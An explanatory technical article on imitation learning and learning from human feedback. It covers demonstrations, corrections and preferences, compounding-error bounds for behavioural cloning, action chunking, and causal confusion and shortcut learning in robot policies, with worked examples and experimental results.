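# Imitation learning and interactive learning from human feedback: methods, failure modes and policy-dependent feedback

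## What an agent can learn from a person

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, meaning a robot or program that acts step by step, learns a skill from the behaviour of a person or another program that already has it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call this person or program the expert. In a related family of methods, a person watches the agent and praises, criticises or compares what it does.

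Both families of methods address the difficulty of writing a reward function, a rule that gives every step a score. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, needs a reward function, but for many everyday tasks nobody can write a good one. Most people can recognise a tidy kitchen, and can tidy one themselves, but would struggle to put "tidy" into a formula. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that defining a valid reward function is often as hard as solving the task.

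### A robot on six squares

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

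A simple example is a robot on a floor of six squares, arranged in two rows of three. The top right square has a charging dock and the bottom right has a stairwell. The robot starts in the bottom middle and can move one square up, down, left or right, unless a wall blocks it. Moving into the dock earns +9, moving into the stairwell earns −10, and either one ends the run. Every other move earns −1. For simplicity, moves always succeed here. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) gives an example in which an agent trying to cross from firm ground to sand succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it was.

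A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Suppose that from its starting square, the half-trained robot goes up half the time, left a quarter of the time, and right, into the stairwell, a quarter of the time. On the other squares it already behaves sensibly, going up from the bottom left and then right along the top row.

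The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with each later reward shrunk by one more factor of γ:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The six-square task ends by itself, so γ can be 1 here.

Three quantities build on the return. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. From the starting square, going up reaches the dock in two moves, so its Q is −1 + 9 = 8. Going left reaches the dock too, in four moves, for −1 − 1 − 1 + 9 = 6. Going right yields −10. The state value V^π(s) is the average of those numbers, weighted by how often the policy picks each action:

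V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q^π(s, a) = ½·8 + ¼·6 + ¼·(−10) = 3

The advantage is the difference between them, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* as roughly how much better or worse an action is than the agent's performance under its current policy. Suppose the robot improves until it always goes up from the start. The floor and the rewards stay the same, and so do the Q values, because the robot's behavior on the other squares has not changed. V at the start rises to 8, so the advantage of every action there falls by the same amount that V rose.

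| Action from the starting square | Q | A for the half-trained robot (V = 3) | A for the improved robot (V = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 8 | +5 | 0 |
| Left (the detour) | 6 | +3 | −2 |
| Right (the stairwell) | −10 | −13 | −18 |

The detour has gone from better than average to worse than average without any change in the detour itself.

The state distribution, d^π(s), is the share of time steps that the agent spends in each state when it follows π. Over a typical hundred runs, the half-trained robot makes 225 decisions: 100 on the starting square, 75 in the top middle and 25 on each of the two left-hand squares. Each left-hand square accounts for about 11 per cent of its decisions. The improved robot never visits these squares, so their share is zero.

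### What the person supplies

A demonstration is a recorded run of an expert doing the task. On the six squares it would consist of two entries, "starting square, up" and "top middle, right". The person must be able to do the task through the robot's controls, such as a joystick or motion-capture glove, or by guiding its arm by hand. The learner gets an action for every state in the demonstration but none for states the expert never visits, so small errors can compound once the learner strays. Some demonstrations, such as videos, record only the states. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call learning from these records implicit imitation, because the learner has to work out which actions produced the changes it sees.

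A correction is a person's response to something the agent is doing. An absolute correction gives the right action for the present state, either by naming it or by taking over the controls. It still requires someone who can do the task, but only at the moments when the agent goes wrong. A relative correction gives a direction, such as "brake harder" or "swing lower". *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) explains that this leaves the size of the change open, so its method treats each relative correction as defining a set of acceptable actions rather than a single target. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, point out that the person then only needs a sense of how changing the action would change the result. They cite agents that became more skilled than their teachers, some of whom could not do the task at all. Relative corrections only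 work for actions that vary by degree, so they don't suit a robot that can only move from cell to cell on a grid.

Many corrections to real robots are physical. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a teacher supervises the robot's attempt and adjusts its motion by hand. The learning method assumes that the adjusted path serves the task better than the original. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds another option, in which the person rearranges the scene instead of moving the arm.

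Evaluative feedback requires less skill, because the person only has to tell good behaviour from bad. The learner receives a positive or negative signal about what it has just done. Celemin and colleagues trace the idea to clicker training, which teaches dogs complicated jobs with hardly any other signals. A negative signal does not identify a better action. If the person scolds the robot for stepping into the stairwell, the scolding does not indicate whether it should have gone up or left. For the same reason, one mistaken scolding can take many further signals to undo.

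A preference requires even less of the person, who watches two runs and picks the better one. The learner receives a single bit of information about whole sequences of actions, so the algorithm must find out which actions made the difference. The preferred run may also still be poor. Preferences have nevertheless become the usual signal for fine-tuning language models, so much so that, as Metz and colleagues observe, many people treat "human feedback" and "human preferences" as the same thing.

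The less a signal reveals about what to do, the more the agent must discover by trial and error. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) calls this the exploration-control spectrum, and places preferences towards the exploration end and demonstrations and corrections towards the control end. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that exploration on a physical robot takes time, equipment and energy, as well as people to supervise each attempt and reset the scene afterwards. A signal that is easy to give can therefore take a lot of time and resources to learn from, because of the number of attempts the agent needs.

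When people choose when to give feedback, rather than being asked for a judgement each time, their silence can also be informative. Metz and colleagues note that saying nothing may mean agreement, and that the moments people choose to comment on are not a random sample of the agent's behaviour.

### Recorded data and a person in the loop

A learner can receive all its human data before training starts or receive it while a person watches it learn. Behavioural cloning and standard inverse reinforcement learning both work from a fixed dataset. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour. Celemin and colleagues reserve the term interactive imitation learning for methods in which the teacher gives feedback as the agent learns and can see how each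 piece of feedback affects it.

The mathematical difference lies in which states count. Let ℓ(π, s) measure how badly policy π does in state s, judged by the human data, and let π_E be the expert's policy. Behavioural cloning looks for the policy that minimises

E[ℓ(π, s)], with s drawn from d^(π_E),

the states that the expert visits. What matters once the robot is on its own is the same average with s drawn from d^π, the states that the learner visits. Nobody can sample those in advance, because they depend on a policy that does not exist yet. Interactive methods get round this by working in rounds: run the current policy, gather feedback on the states it reaches, update the policy and run it again.

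Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis mark a method as "online" if the agent practises in its environment during training, even if no person is present. In generative adversarial imitation learning, for instance, the agent practises while a second network learns to tell its behaviour from human demonstrations. The agent visits different states as it learns, but the set of demonstrations stays fixed.

Surveys classify the field differently depending on what they compare. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis sort methods by what the expert's data contain and what the learner tries to recover. Explicit imitation uses states and actions, implicit imitation uses only states, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer why the expert acted as it did. Celemin and colleagues sort interactive methods by whether feedback evaluates the agent or tells it what to do, and by whether it is absolute or relative.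 This gives four kinds of feedback: rewards, preferences, absolute corrections and relative corrections. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* uses much the same four kinds, first dividing feedback into "how well" the agent performs and "how to improve", then dividing each into absolute and relative. Gao and colleagues treat the sources of data and feedback separately from the methods that learn from them, which is sensible because several algorithms can learn from the same recording.

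Metz and colleagues, who surveyed 141 papers, use nine dimensions to classify human feedback. One dimension, whether the feedback concerns behaviour the person has observed or imagined, bears directly on how feedback depends on the learner. Ratings and preferences usually concern observed behaviour, which the agent's own policy produces. Demonstrations concern imagined behaviour, so in principle an expert could record them without ever seeing the learner act. In practice, they note, people often demonstrate in response to a mistake they have just seen the agent make.

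### Three routes from policy to feedback

Celemin and colleagues represent the teacher as a function, H, that determines at each step whether the person gives feedback and what that feedback is. In the simplest version, H depends only on the state and the action. A fuller version would be H(s, a, π, z), where π is the learner's policy and z is what the person currently perceives, believes and wants. The policy can then affect the feedback at three points.

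The learner's policy can affect feedback through the situation, s, by determining which situations come up. A driving instructor whose pupil keeps stalling in the car park gives plenty of advice about the clutch and none about joining a motorway, because the pupil has not reached one. Takeovers narrow the coverage further. *OHP-RL* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which people intervene only when the learner gets into trouble or reaches an unfamiliar situation. This dependence is partly the purpose of interactive teaching, because it concentrates feedback where the learner makes mistakes. But a dataset gathered around a weak policy may be of little use to a strong one.

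H can also depend directly on the policy, so the same action can get different feedback as the policy changes. A child who ties a loose, lopsided bow hears "well done" in the week she first manages it and "do that again properly" a year later. Her parent's standard for a good bow has not changed. The praise meant "better than you usually do", and she now usually does better. If an algorithm treats each signal as a fixed score for the action, the parent's responses will look inconsistent. If the person's feedback follows the advantage, the detour on the six squares gets +3 when the half-trained robot takes it and −2 when the improved one does. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) offers a similar hypothesis, that people who score an agent in real time reward mere trying early on and expect results later. MacGlashan and colleagues tested for this dependence experimentally and built a learning algorithm, COACH,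 around it.

Finally, the policy can act on z by changing what the person sees or wants. Suppose a flatmate tidies the kitchen by pushing everything into a cupboard. Someone who has not opened the cupboard thanks them for a clean kitchen, judging only what the flatmate has left in view. After some months of bare worktops, that person may also come to prefer them and object to a kettle that nobody minded before. The flatmate's behaviour has then changed the standard used to judge it. Formal treatments often leave out these effects. Celemin and colleagues acknowledge that people may revise their understanding of a task while teaching it, but hold H fixed for simplicity.

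## Behavioural cloning and why small errors compound

Behavioural cloning avoids all three kinds of dependence because the expert finishes recording before the learner has a policy. But this also means the learner gets no guidance about situations that only its own mistakes would create.

### Learning a skill as a prediction problem

Given n demonstrations of T steps each, training searches a set of policies, called the policy class Π, for the one that best predicts the expert's actions. Π might be all the functions that a neural network of a given size can compute with different weights.

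What counts as best depends on the loss. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from the simplest one, the share of recorded steps on which the policy picks a different action from the expert:

L(π) = (1/nT) Σᵢ Σₜ 1[π(sᵢₜ) ≠ aᵢₜ]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match. For numerical actions, such as steering angles, the squared error (π(s) − a)² is more useful because it penalises small errors less than large ones. A policy that outputs probabilities can use the log loss, log(1/π(a | s)), where a is the recorded action. The loss is 0.11 if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives it a probability of 0.1.

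On the six squares, any policy that reproduces the demonstration's two moves has zero loss, whatever it does on the two left-hand squares.

Behavioural cloning goes back to ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a van from camera images. Foster and colleagues trace the squared-error version to Pomerleau's 1988 paper.

Supervised fine-tuning of language models has the same form as behavioural cloning. The demonstrations are example answers, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is the log loss. The environment is simpler than a road, because each action just adds a token to the text.

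In robotics, two changes to the basic recipe have become common. One deals with experts who have several good options. Suppose half the demonstrations steer 30 degrees left around a post and half steer 30 degrees right. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, zero degrees, which goes straight into the post. Diffusion policies avoid averaging. During training, the program adds random noise to the recorded actions, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy actions and the camera images. At run time the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in steps, which brings it to one of the valid options. Flow matching reaches the same end by a more direct path. For a recorded action a, random noise z and a number τ between 0 and 1, the network sees the mixture

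x = (1 − τ)z + τa

and learns to output the direction a − z, using squared error. To act, the policy draws a fresh z and follows the predicted directions in small steps. Different draws can lead to different sides of the post.

The other change is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of future actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before taking the next. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, compared four widely used robot policies that all predict chunks. One, ACT, issued 100 actions at a time, or about 3.3 seconds of movement.

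### Why the loss can grow with the square of the task's length

Behavioural cloning trains a policy on states the expert visited, but the policy has to act in the states it reaches itself. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the number of steps.

A short argument gives the same bound. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step t, measured on the states the expert visits, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the T steps. Now start the learner and the expert in the same state and give them the same luck. They go through identical states until their first disagreement, so the chance that this happens at step t is at most εₜ. Nothing in the training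 data constrains what the learner does after that, and it could lose all the reward from the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Writing J for a policy's expected return from the start,

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ Σₜ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = εT²

One factor of T counts the chances to go wrong, and the other counts the steps that may suffer for it.

Take a task of 100 steps, with one unit of reward per step and a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each. If every mistake is undone at once, each costs one unit and the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If a mistake is never recovered from, the learner earns the reward at step t only if it has made no mistake up to and including that step, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. The expected loss is then

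Σₜ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) = 100 − 62.8 ≈ 37

The same sum for other settings shows how the loss grows:

| Chance of a mistake per step | Steps | Loss if undone at once | Loss if never recovered from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 114 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the task length almost quadruples the loss. The loss grows more slowly at the higher rate because most long runs have already failed and can lose little more.

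Ross and Bagnell also used a three-state problem to show that no better general bound in terms of ε exists. Most tasks fall between the two extremes. A task's recoverability is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert then takes over, and it determines how much interactive methods such as DAgger can gain.

### When longer tasks need not be harder

The error rate in the table stays fixed as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues show that under certain conditions it would fall, because longer demonstrations give more chances to rule out policies that differ from the expert's.

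A policy that errs independently on 1 per cent of steps makes at least one mistake in 63 per cent of 100-step runs and 87 per cent of 200-step runs. Given a hundred demonstrations of either length, it would disagree with most of them at some step. If Π contains the expert's own policy, which disagrees with none of them, training would select that policy or one very close to it. The bound εT² still holds, but with a smaller ε.

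Their proof therefore looks at whole runs. Let ρ be the probability that a run contains at least one disagreement between learner and expert, and let R_max be the most reward a run can bring. A run without a disagreement loses nothing, so the expected loss is at most R_max · ρ. The value of ρ is also the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, since the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The shift from the expert's states to the learner's, which caused the trouble before, therefore adds nothing to the bound. Minimising log loss on n independent demonstrations keeps ρ small, and the result is

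J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8 R_max · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 14 per cent of R_max. T does not appear in the formula. If a task pays a fixed total reward, such as one unit for reaching the goal, the bound does not depend on its length at all. If it pays up to one unit per step, R_max equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

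The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The class contains the expert.** If the best policy in Π still errs on a share of steps, and training simply counts mistakes, that share comes back multiplied by both R_max and T. Log loss can avoid the factor T, but only if some policy in Π is close to the expert in a much stricter sense.
- **One set of weights serves every step.** A class with a separate policy for each step has so many members that log|Π| grows with T. With rewards at every step, the quadratic dependence returns.
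- **The expert is deterministic.** If the expert chooses at random among actions, the error shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n. With rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T².

Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better across all policy classes, even when mistakes are easy to recover from. They still expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons the standard theory does not capture.

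They tested the prediction on tasks they could lengthen without making them harder. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk to the right. In the Atari game Beamrider, the player shoots down enemies. For each task, they recorded a trained neural network as the expert, then trained a fresh network of the same design to imitate it with log loss, using runs of 50 to 500 steps. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return was the same at every length. As runs got longer, the gap between the expert's return and the imitator's barely changed in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider, perhaps because longer runs contain more state-action pairs.

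In a third test, a small language model had to close sequences of brackets in the right order, and the shortfall grew with the length of the sequence. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because longer sequences need a more complicated policy. In every test the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, which guaranteed the first assumption. The assumption can fail with human demonstrators, because they may respond to things the robot's cameras do not show, and then no setting of the network's weights will reproduce their choices.

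### Why continuous actions are different

A language model can pick the same token as the expert, but a robot that outputs a joint angle will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows how much this difference matters. In its example, a learner given n exact samples of a function whose slope is at most 1 can get within about 1/n of the right output, but it is still wrong almost everywhere if only an exact match counts as correct.

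Small inaccuracies would be harmless if their effects stayed small, but a learner may react to them in the wrong way. A one-dimensional version of the argument shows how. A system has position x and evolves as

xₜ₊₁ = ξρxₜ + uₜ

where u is the action, ρ is slightly above 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1. The expert knows ξ and plays u = −ξρx, which brings the system back to zero in one step. From then on the demonstration contains only zeros, which reveal nothing about ξ. The learner then makes a small error and ends up at x = 1 millimetre. Close to zero, any smooth deterministic policy that has learned to do nothing at zero behaves like u = kx for some number k, so each step multiplies the deviation by ξρ + k. A k that shrinks the deviation when ξ is +1 enlarges it when ξ is −1, and no choice of k gets both factors below ρ in size. Even with the safest choice, k = 0, and ρ = 1.05, the millimetre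 becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

This system drifts away even without control, which may make the example look unfair, so the main theorem uses strongly stable systems. In these, the effect of any disturbance decays exponentially fast, both without control and under the expert's control. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of such systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Any smooth policy that matches the demonstrations destabilises at least one system of the pair. Over T steps, the error when the policy is run is then at least about 1.05ᵀ times the error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result holds for any method that learns from the demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice, as long as the final policy is smooth and any randomness in it does not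 depend on the state.

In experiments on a system of this kind, the learned policies' prediction error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but the policies performed worse when run. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the effects of those actions on the system kept fading. A developer watching only the validation loss would have thought the training was going well.

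These findings are consistent with those of Foster and colleagues. The log-loss bound multiplies R_max by a distance between the learner's runs and the expert's, and that distance is small only if the learner often reproduces the expert's actions exactly. With continuous actions and a deterministic expert, the distance stays at its maximum, so the bound still holds but guarantees nothing. Rounding the actions to a finite list does not solve the problem, because the rounding error can grow exponentially.

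Walker2d has continuous actions too, and the policies trained to imitate its demonstrations performed well over runs of 500 steps. This is possible because the exponential result describes the worst case in a family of problems. Some tasks damp the learner's errors even when its reactions are slightly wrong. The demonstrations alone may not show whether a given task does this.

### What chunks and noise add

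The exponential growth comes from a loop in which the learner's error changes the state, the learner reacts wrongly to the new state, and its reaction enlarges the error. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that action chunking can break this loop. While the robot carries out a chunk of actions, it does not react to new states, and in a stable system the deviation shrinks during that time.

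Suppose, for illustration, that the policy's reaction to each new observation triples the deviation, while the system's own dynamics shrink it by a tenth per step. A policy that observes at every step multiplies the deviation by 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 each step. A policy that observes every eleven steps multiplies it by 3 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.94 per observation, so the deviation shrinks towards zero. In the full theorem, the required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the policy. With long enough chunks, the error over a whole run is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's states, however long the run.

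The proof requires a system that is stable without feedback from the policy. Many robot arms meet this condition because a fast low-level controller moves the hand towards whatever position the policy commands. Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on a simulated tool-hanging task, using models trained on 100 expert runs. Carrying out somewhat longer chunks raised success sharply, while training the model to predict further ahead made much less difference. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking made performance far worse.

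For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid exponential error in the worst case if it has only ordinary expert demonstrations, so the data have to change. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple way to change them, which is to add random noise to the expert's actions as the system carries them out but record the actions the expert intended. The expert then has to correct the disturbances, and the corrections become training data. In the one-dimensional example, a single nudge away from zero would be enough, because the expert's response would reveal ξ. Noise is also efficient, because it enters through the same controls as the learner's mistakes and pushes the system furthest in the directions where those mistakes would grow fastest.

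The recorded actions must be the ones the expert intended, because learning from the noisy actions was catastrophic on HalfCheetah. Some runs should also be free of noise, since disturbed runs drift away from the path the learner should normally follow. With an even mix of noisy and noise-free runs, and for smooth systems that are stable under the expert's control, the error over a run is at most proportional to T times the error on the training data. In simulation, this single round of data collection did about as well as DAgger, which asks the expert for new labels after each round of training.

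Zhang and colleagues used trained networks as experts, and these can output an intended action however much the noise disturbs the robot. A person steering a robot arm by hand would find this harder. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that uniform noise suits highly dexterous robots.

### How many demonstrations a real robot needs

A laboratory cannot work out from these bounds how many demonstrations to record. Cowling measured this for one task on the SO-101, a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The robot had to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds and ignore two red balls. One operator recorded the demonstrations by remote control. Cowling trained each type of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, tested every model on the same ten layouts, and scored 1,340 attempts in all.

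ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch. SmolVLA and π0.5 are larger models that had already trained on data from other robots. The table gives each model's successes out of total attempts with its best training recipe.

| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5 | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
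| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

Pretraining helped a lot when demonstrations were scarce. From 100 demonstrations onwards, ACT scored higher than π0.5, but the gap is too small, given the number of attempts, to show which is better. The levelling-off of scores in the table as the datasets grow is also hard to interpret, because Cowling kept the number of training steps fixed. A model with 200 demonstrations therefore saw each frame about 17 times less often than a model with 12, and the models with larger datasets may have needed longer training.

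How a developer fine-tunes a model can matter more than how much data they use. When Cowling trained only small add-on matrices in π0.5, about 0.07 per cent of its weights, the model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. When he trained the entire part of the network that produces actions, it succeeded in 130 of 200.

With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper away from the ball. With 25 or 50, it mostly reached the ball but often lost its grip, and with 100 or more it rarely had either problem. Cowling's counts also give a rough idea of how well the policies recovered from mistakes. ACT succeeded in 127 of 165 attempts when its first grasp caught the ball, but in only 23 of 135 when it missed. This comparison exaggerates the effect of a miss, because most misses came from models trained on few demonstrations, which were also worse at the rest of the task. Still, the results are much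 closer to the right-hand column of the worked example than to a task in which mistakes are corrected immediately.

In another kind of failure, the arm never moved. Each demonstration began with a pause before the operator started, typically 2.8 seconds long. Diffusion Policy, trained on the full recordings, stayed still in 106 of 110 attempts. The operator made no mistake by pausing, but a policy that copies the pause stays in the same state, so it waits again. After Cowling cut the pauses from the recordings, Diffusion Policy stayed still in 15 of 150 attempts. SmolVLA had the same problem in 94 of 200 attempts.

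Chunk length explains part of this. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, so many of their training examples contained only waiting. ACT's longer chunks usually included the start of the movement, and ACT never froze. π0.5 never froze either, although its chunks were as short as SmolVLA's, and Cowling has no explanation for that.

### General models as robot policies

In 2026 several groups tried doing without robot training. *Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot without changing the model's weights. The model received camera images and sent movement commands on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each. It succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts when it had no record of its earlier actions, and in 19 when it had a record of those actions and their results. It succeeded in 23 when the system also planned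 the task and stored lessons from earlier attempts.

Demonstrations included in the model's input still affected its behaviour. Astra grasped the near corners, retried the fold and eventually gave up after it was shown a flawless demonstration of towel folding. When the demonstration included a recovery, it checked that it had caught the edge of the towel and pulled the towel closer. This is a single example, but it is consistent with the argument for recording corrections as well as clean runs.

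General models are not yet a practical replacement for trained policies. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon et al., 2026) tested nine of them on real robot arms and found that they could do a variety of tasks, but not precisely or efficiently enough to finish within a reasonable number of actions. They also seem better at deciding where to move than at controlling the motors. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), Astra's success rate fell by more than 20 percentage points, to 20 per cent or less, when it had to command the joints directly.

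A large model can also be too slow to control a robot directly, because the robot may need a new command many times a second. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes using the large model to generate demonstrations, then training a small, fast policy on them. The examples given to the large model include short segments that show how to correct physical errors.

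## Copying the wrong causes

A cloned policy can predict the expert's actions almost perfectly on recorded data and still fail when it takes control, because it has learned to rely on something that did not cause those actions. More demonstrations of the same kind contain the same misleading pattern, so they do little to correct the error.

### The brake light

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two policies that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. The first policy can predict nearly all the braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in front of the car. Its loss is also low on held-out recordings, because the light comes on with braking there too. When this policy drives the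 car, it brakes only if the light is already on, but the light doesn't come on until it brakes, so it never starts braking.

The pedestrian is a cause of the expert's action, while the light is a nuisance variable, which accompanies the action without influencing it. Causal confusion occurs when the learned policy acts on a nuisance variable. Nothing in supervised learning favors the cause when both predict the action equally well.

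To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five simulated tasks, including the Atari game Pong, where it appeared as a small number on the screen. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without this addition, and all of them reached almost zero validation error. But the policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, they scored lower despite having lower validation loss. Wang and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in a driving experiment. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions.

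The proposed remedy is to experiment. If the input has n separate variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. A single network learns a policy for every set by training with random variables switched off:

π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G)

Here G is a list of n ones and zeros, and x ⊙ G keeps the variables marked 1 and sets the others to zero. Many choices of G fit the demonstrations equally well, so the algorithm has to gather new evidence. It can run the policies and compare their total rewards, or ask the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree. A linear model estimates how much each variable helps, so the algorithm doesn't have to test all 2ⁿ choices of G.

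On MountainCar and Hopper, two simple control tasks, running the policies identified the true causes within tens of episodes. Querying the expert also helped on these tasks and took far fewer queries than DAgger, but it did not work on the Atari games. The method needs variables that it can switch off one at a time. Images don't come divided into such variables, so for Atari a second network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. This compression alone lowered the scores somewhat.

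In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the causal explanation. They point out that the learner in these tasks can see everything relevant, so cloning would find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation. They attribute the failure to a feedback loop in which the policy's action changes its next input, so errors compound especially fast when the policy relies on the brake light. Their argument depends on the data covering every situation. Ordinary driving contains few moments when the light doesn't match the driver's action, chiefly when the driver first presses the pedal, and more hours of ordinary driving do not increase their share of the data.

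An engineer can check whether a policy has copied the wrong cause by changing only the suspect variable in a recorded frame. If the policy no longer brakes for a pedestrian when someone edits out the dashboard's brake indicator light, it has learned the wrong rule. A policy that suffers only from compounding error would still brake, because the rest of the frame is familiar.

### Shortcuts in pretrained robot policies

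In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. They fine-tuned the models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own angle, and then swapped the angles. The model π0 then attempted the task that matched the camera angle instead of the instruction in 99 per cent of trials, and π0.5 did so in all of them. With the original angles, π0 succeeded in 70 per cent of trials and π0.5 in 66 per cent, so an ordinary evaluation would not have exposed the problem.

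The smaller SmolVLA never followed the camera angle, but it completed the instructed task in only 10 per cent of the swapped trials. All the models had the same fine-tuning data, so the data alone cannot explain the difference.

Gerigk and colleagues also tried to make the shortcut harder to learn. They trained a second network to identify the task from the image features, while training the policy's visual layers to prevent this. The instruction then becomes a more reliable signal of the task than the image. This cut π0's shortcut rate from 99 per cent to zero and raised its success in swapped trials from zero to 48 per cent. With π0.5, the method failed in one of three training runs, and average success with the original angles fell to 45 per cent.

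Inputs that engineers routinely include can mislead a policy. Most robot policies receive joint positions along with camera images. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) found that policies use the joint positions to memorise the training movements. Policies that relied on wide-angle wrist cameras alone succeeded in 85 per cent of trials at new heights, compared with zero for policies that also received joint positions. At new horizontal positions, the success rates were 64 and 6 per cent.

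In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a shortcut that more data cannot remove. A small network learns to correct a large, frozen policy, and its training target is the human's action minus the large policy's action. If the small network receives the large policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action, and then has to learn the human's whole action from the images. Guo and colleagues prove that this is the same problem as cloning the human from scratch, provided the small network can represent any function. They therefore withhold the large policy's action from the small network.

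### Repeating the previous action

A policy that sees its recent history can often predict the expert's next action by repeating the last one. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and switches between accelerating and braking every ten seconds on average. A policy that always repeats the previous action is right on 99 per cent of recorded steps, but it never starts or stops the car. The worked example of compounding error has the same 1 per cent error rate, but here every mistake occurs when the driver reacted to something.

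*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that researchers have called this the copycat problem, the inertia problem and causal confusion. Leaving past actions out of the input does not solve the problem, because the network can infer them from successive images. But it helps to know that the nuisance variable is the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets that action directly, so its method can work from recordings alone, without the experiments that de Haan and colleagues needed.

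Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measure copying in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*. They train a small network to predict each action from the previous one, once on the expert's runs and once on the learner's, and divide the first error by the second. A ratio above 1 means the learner's actions are easier to predict from the previous action than the expert's are, which compounding error gives no particular reason to expect.

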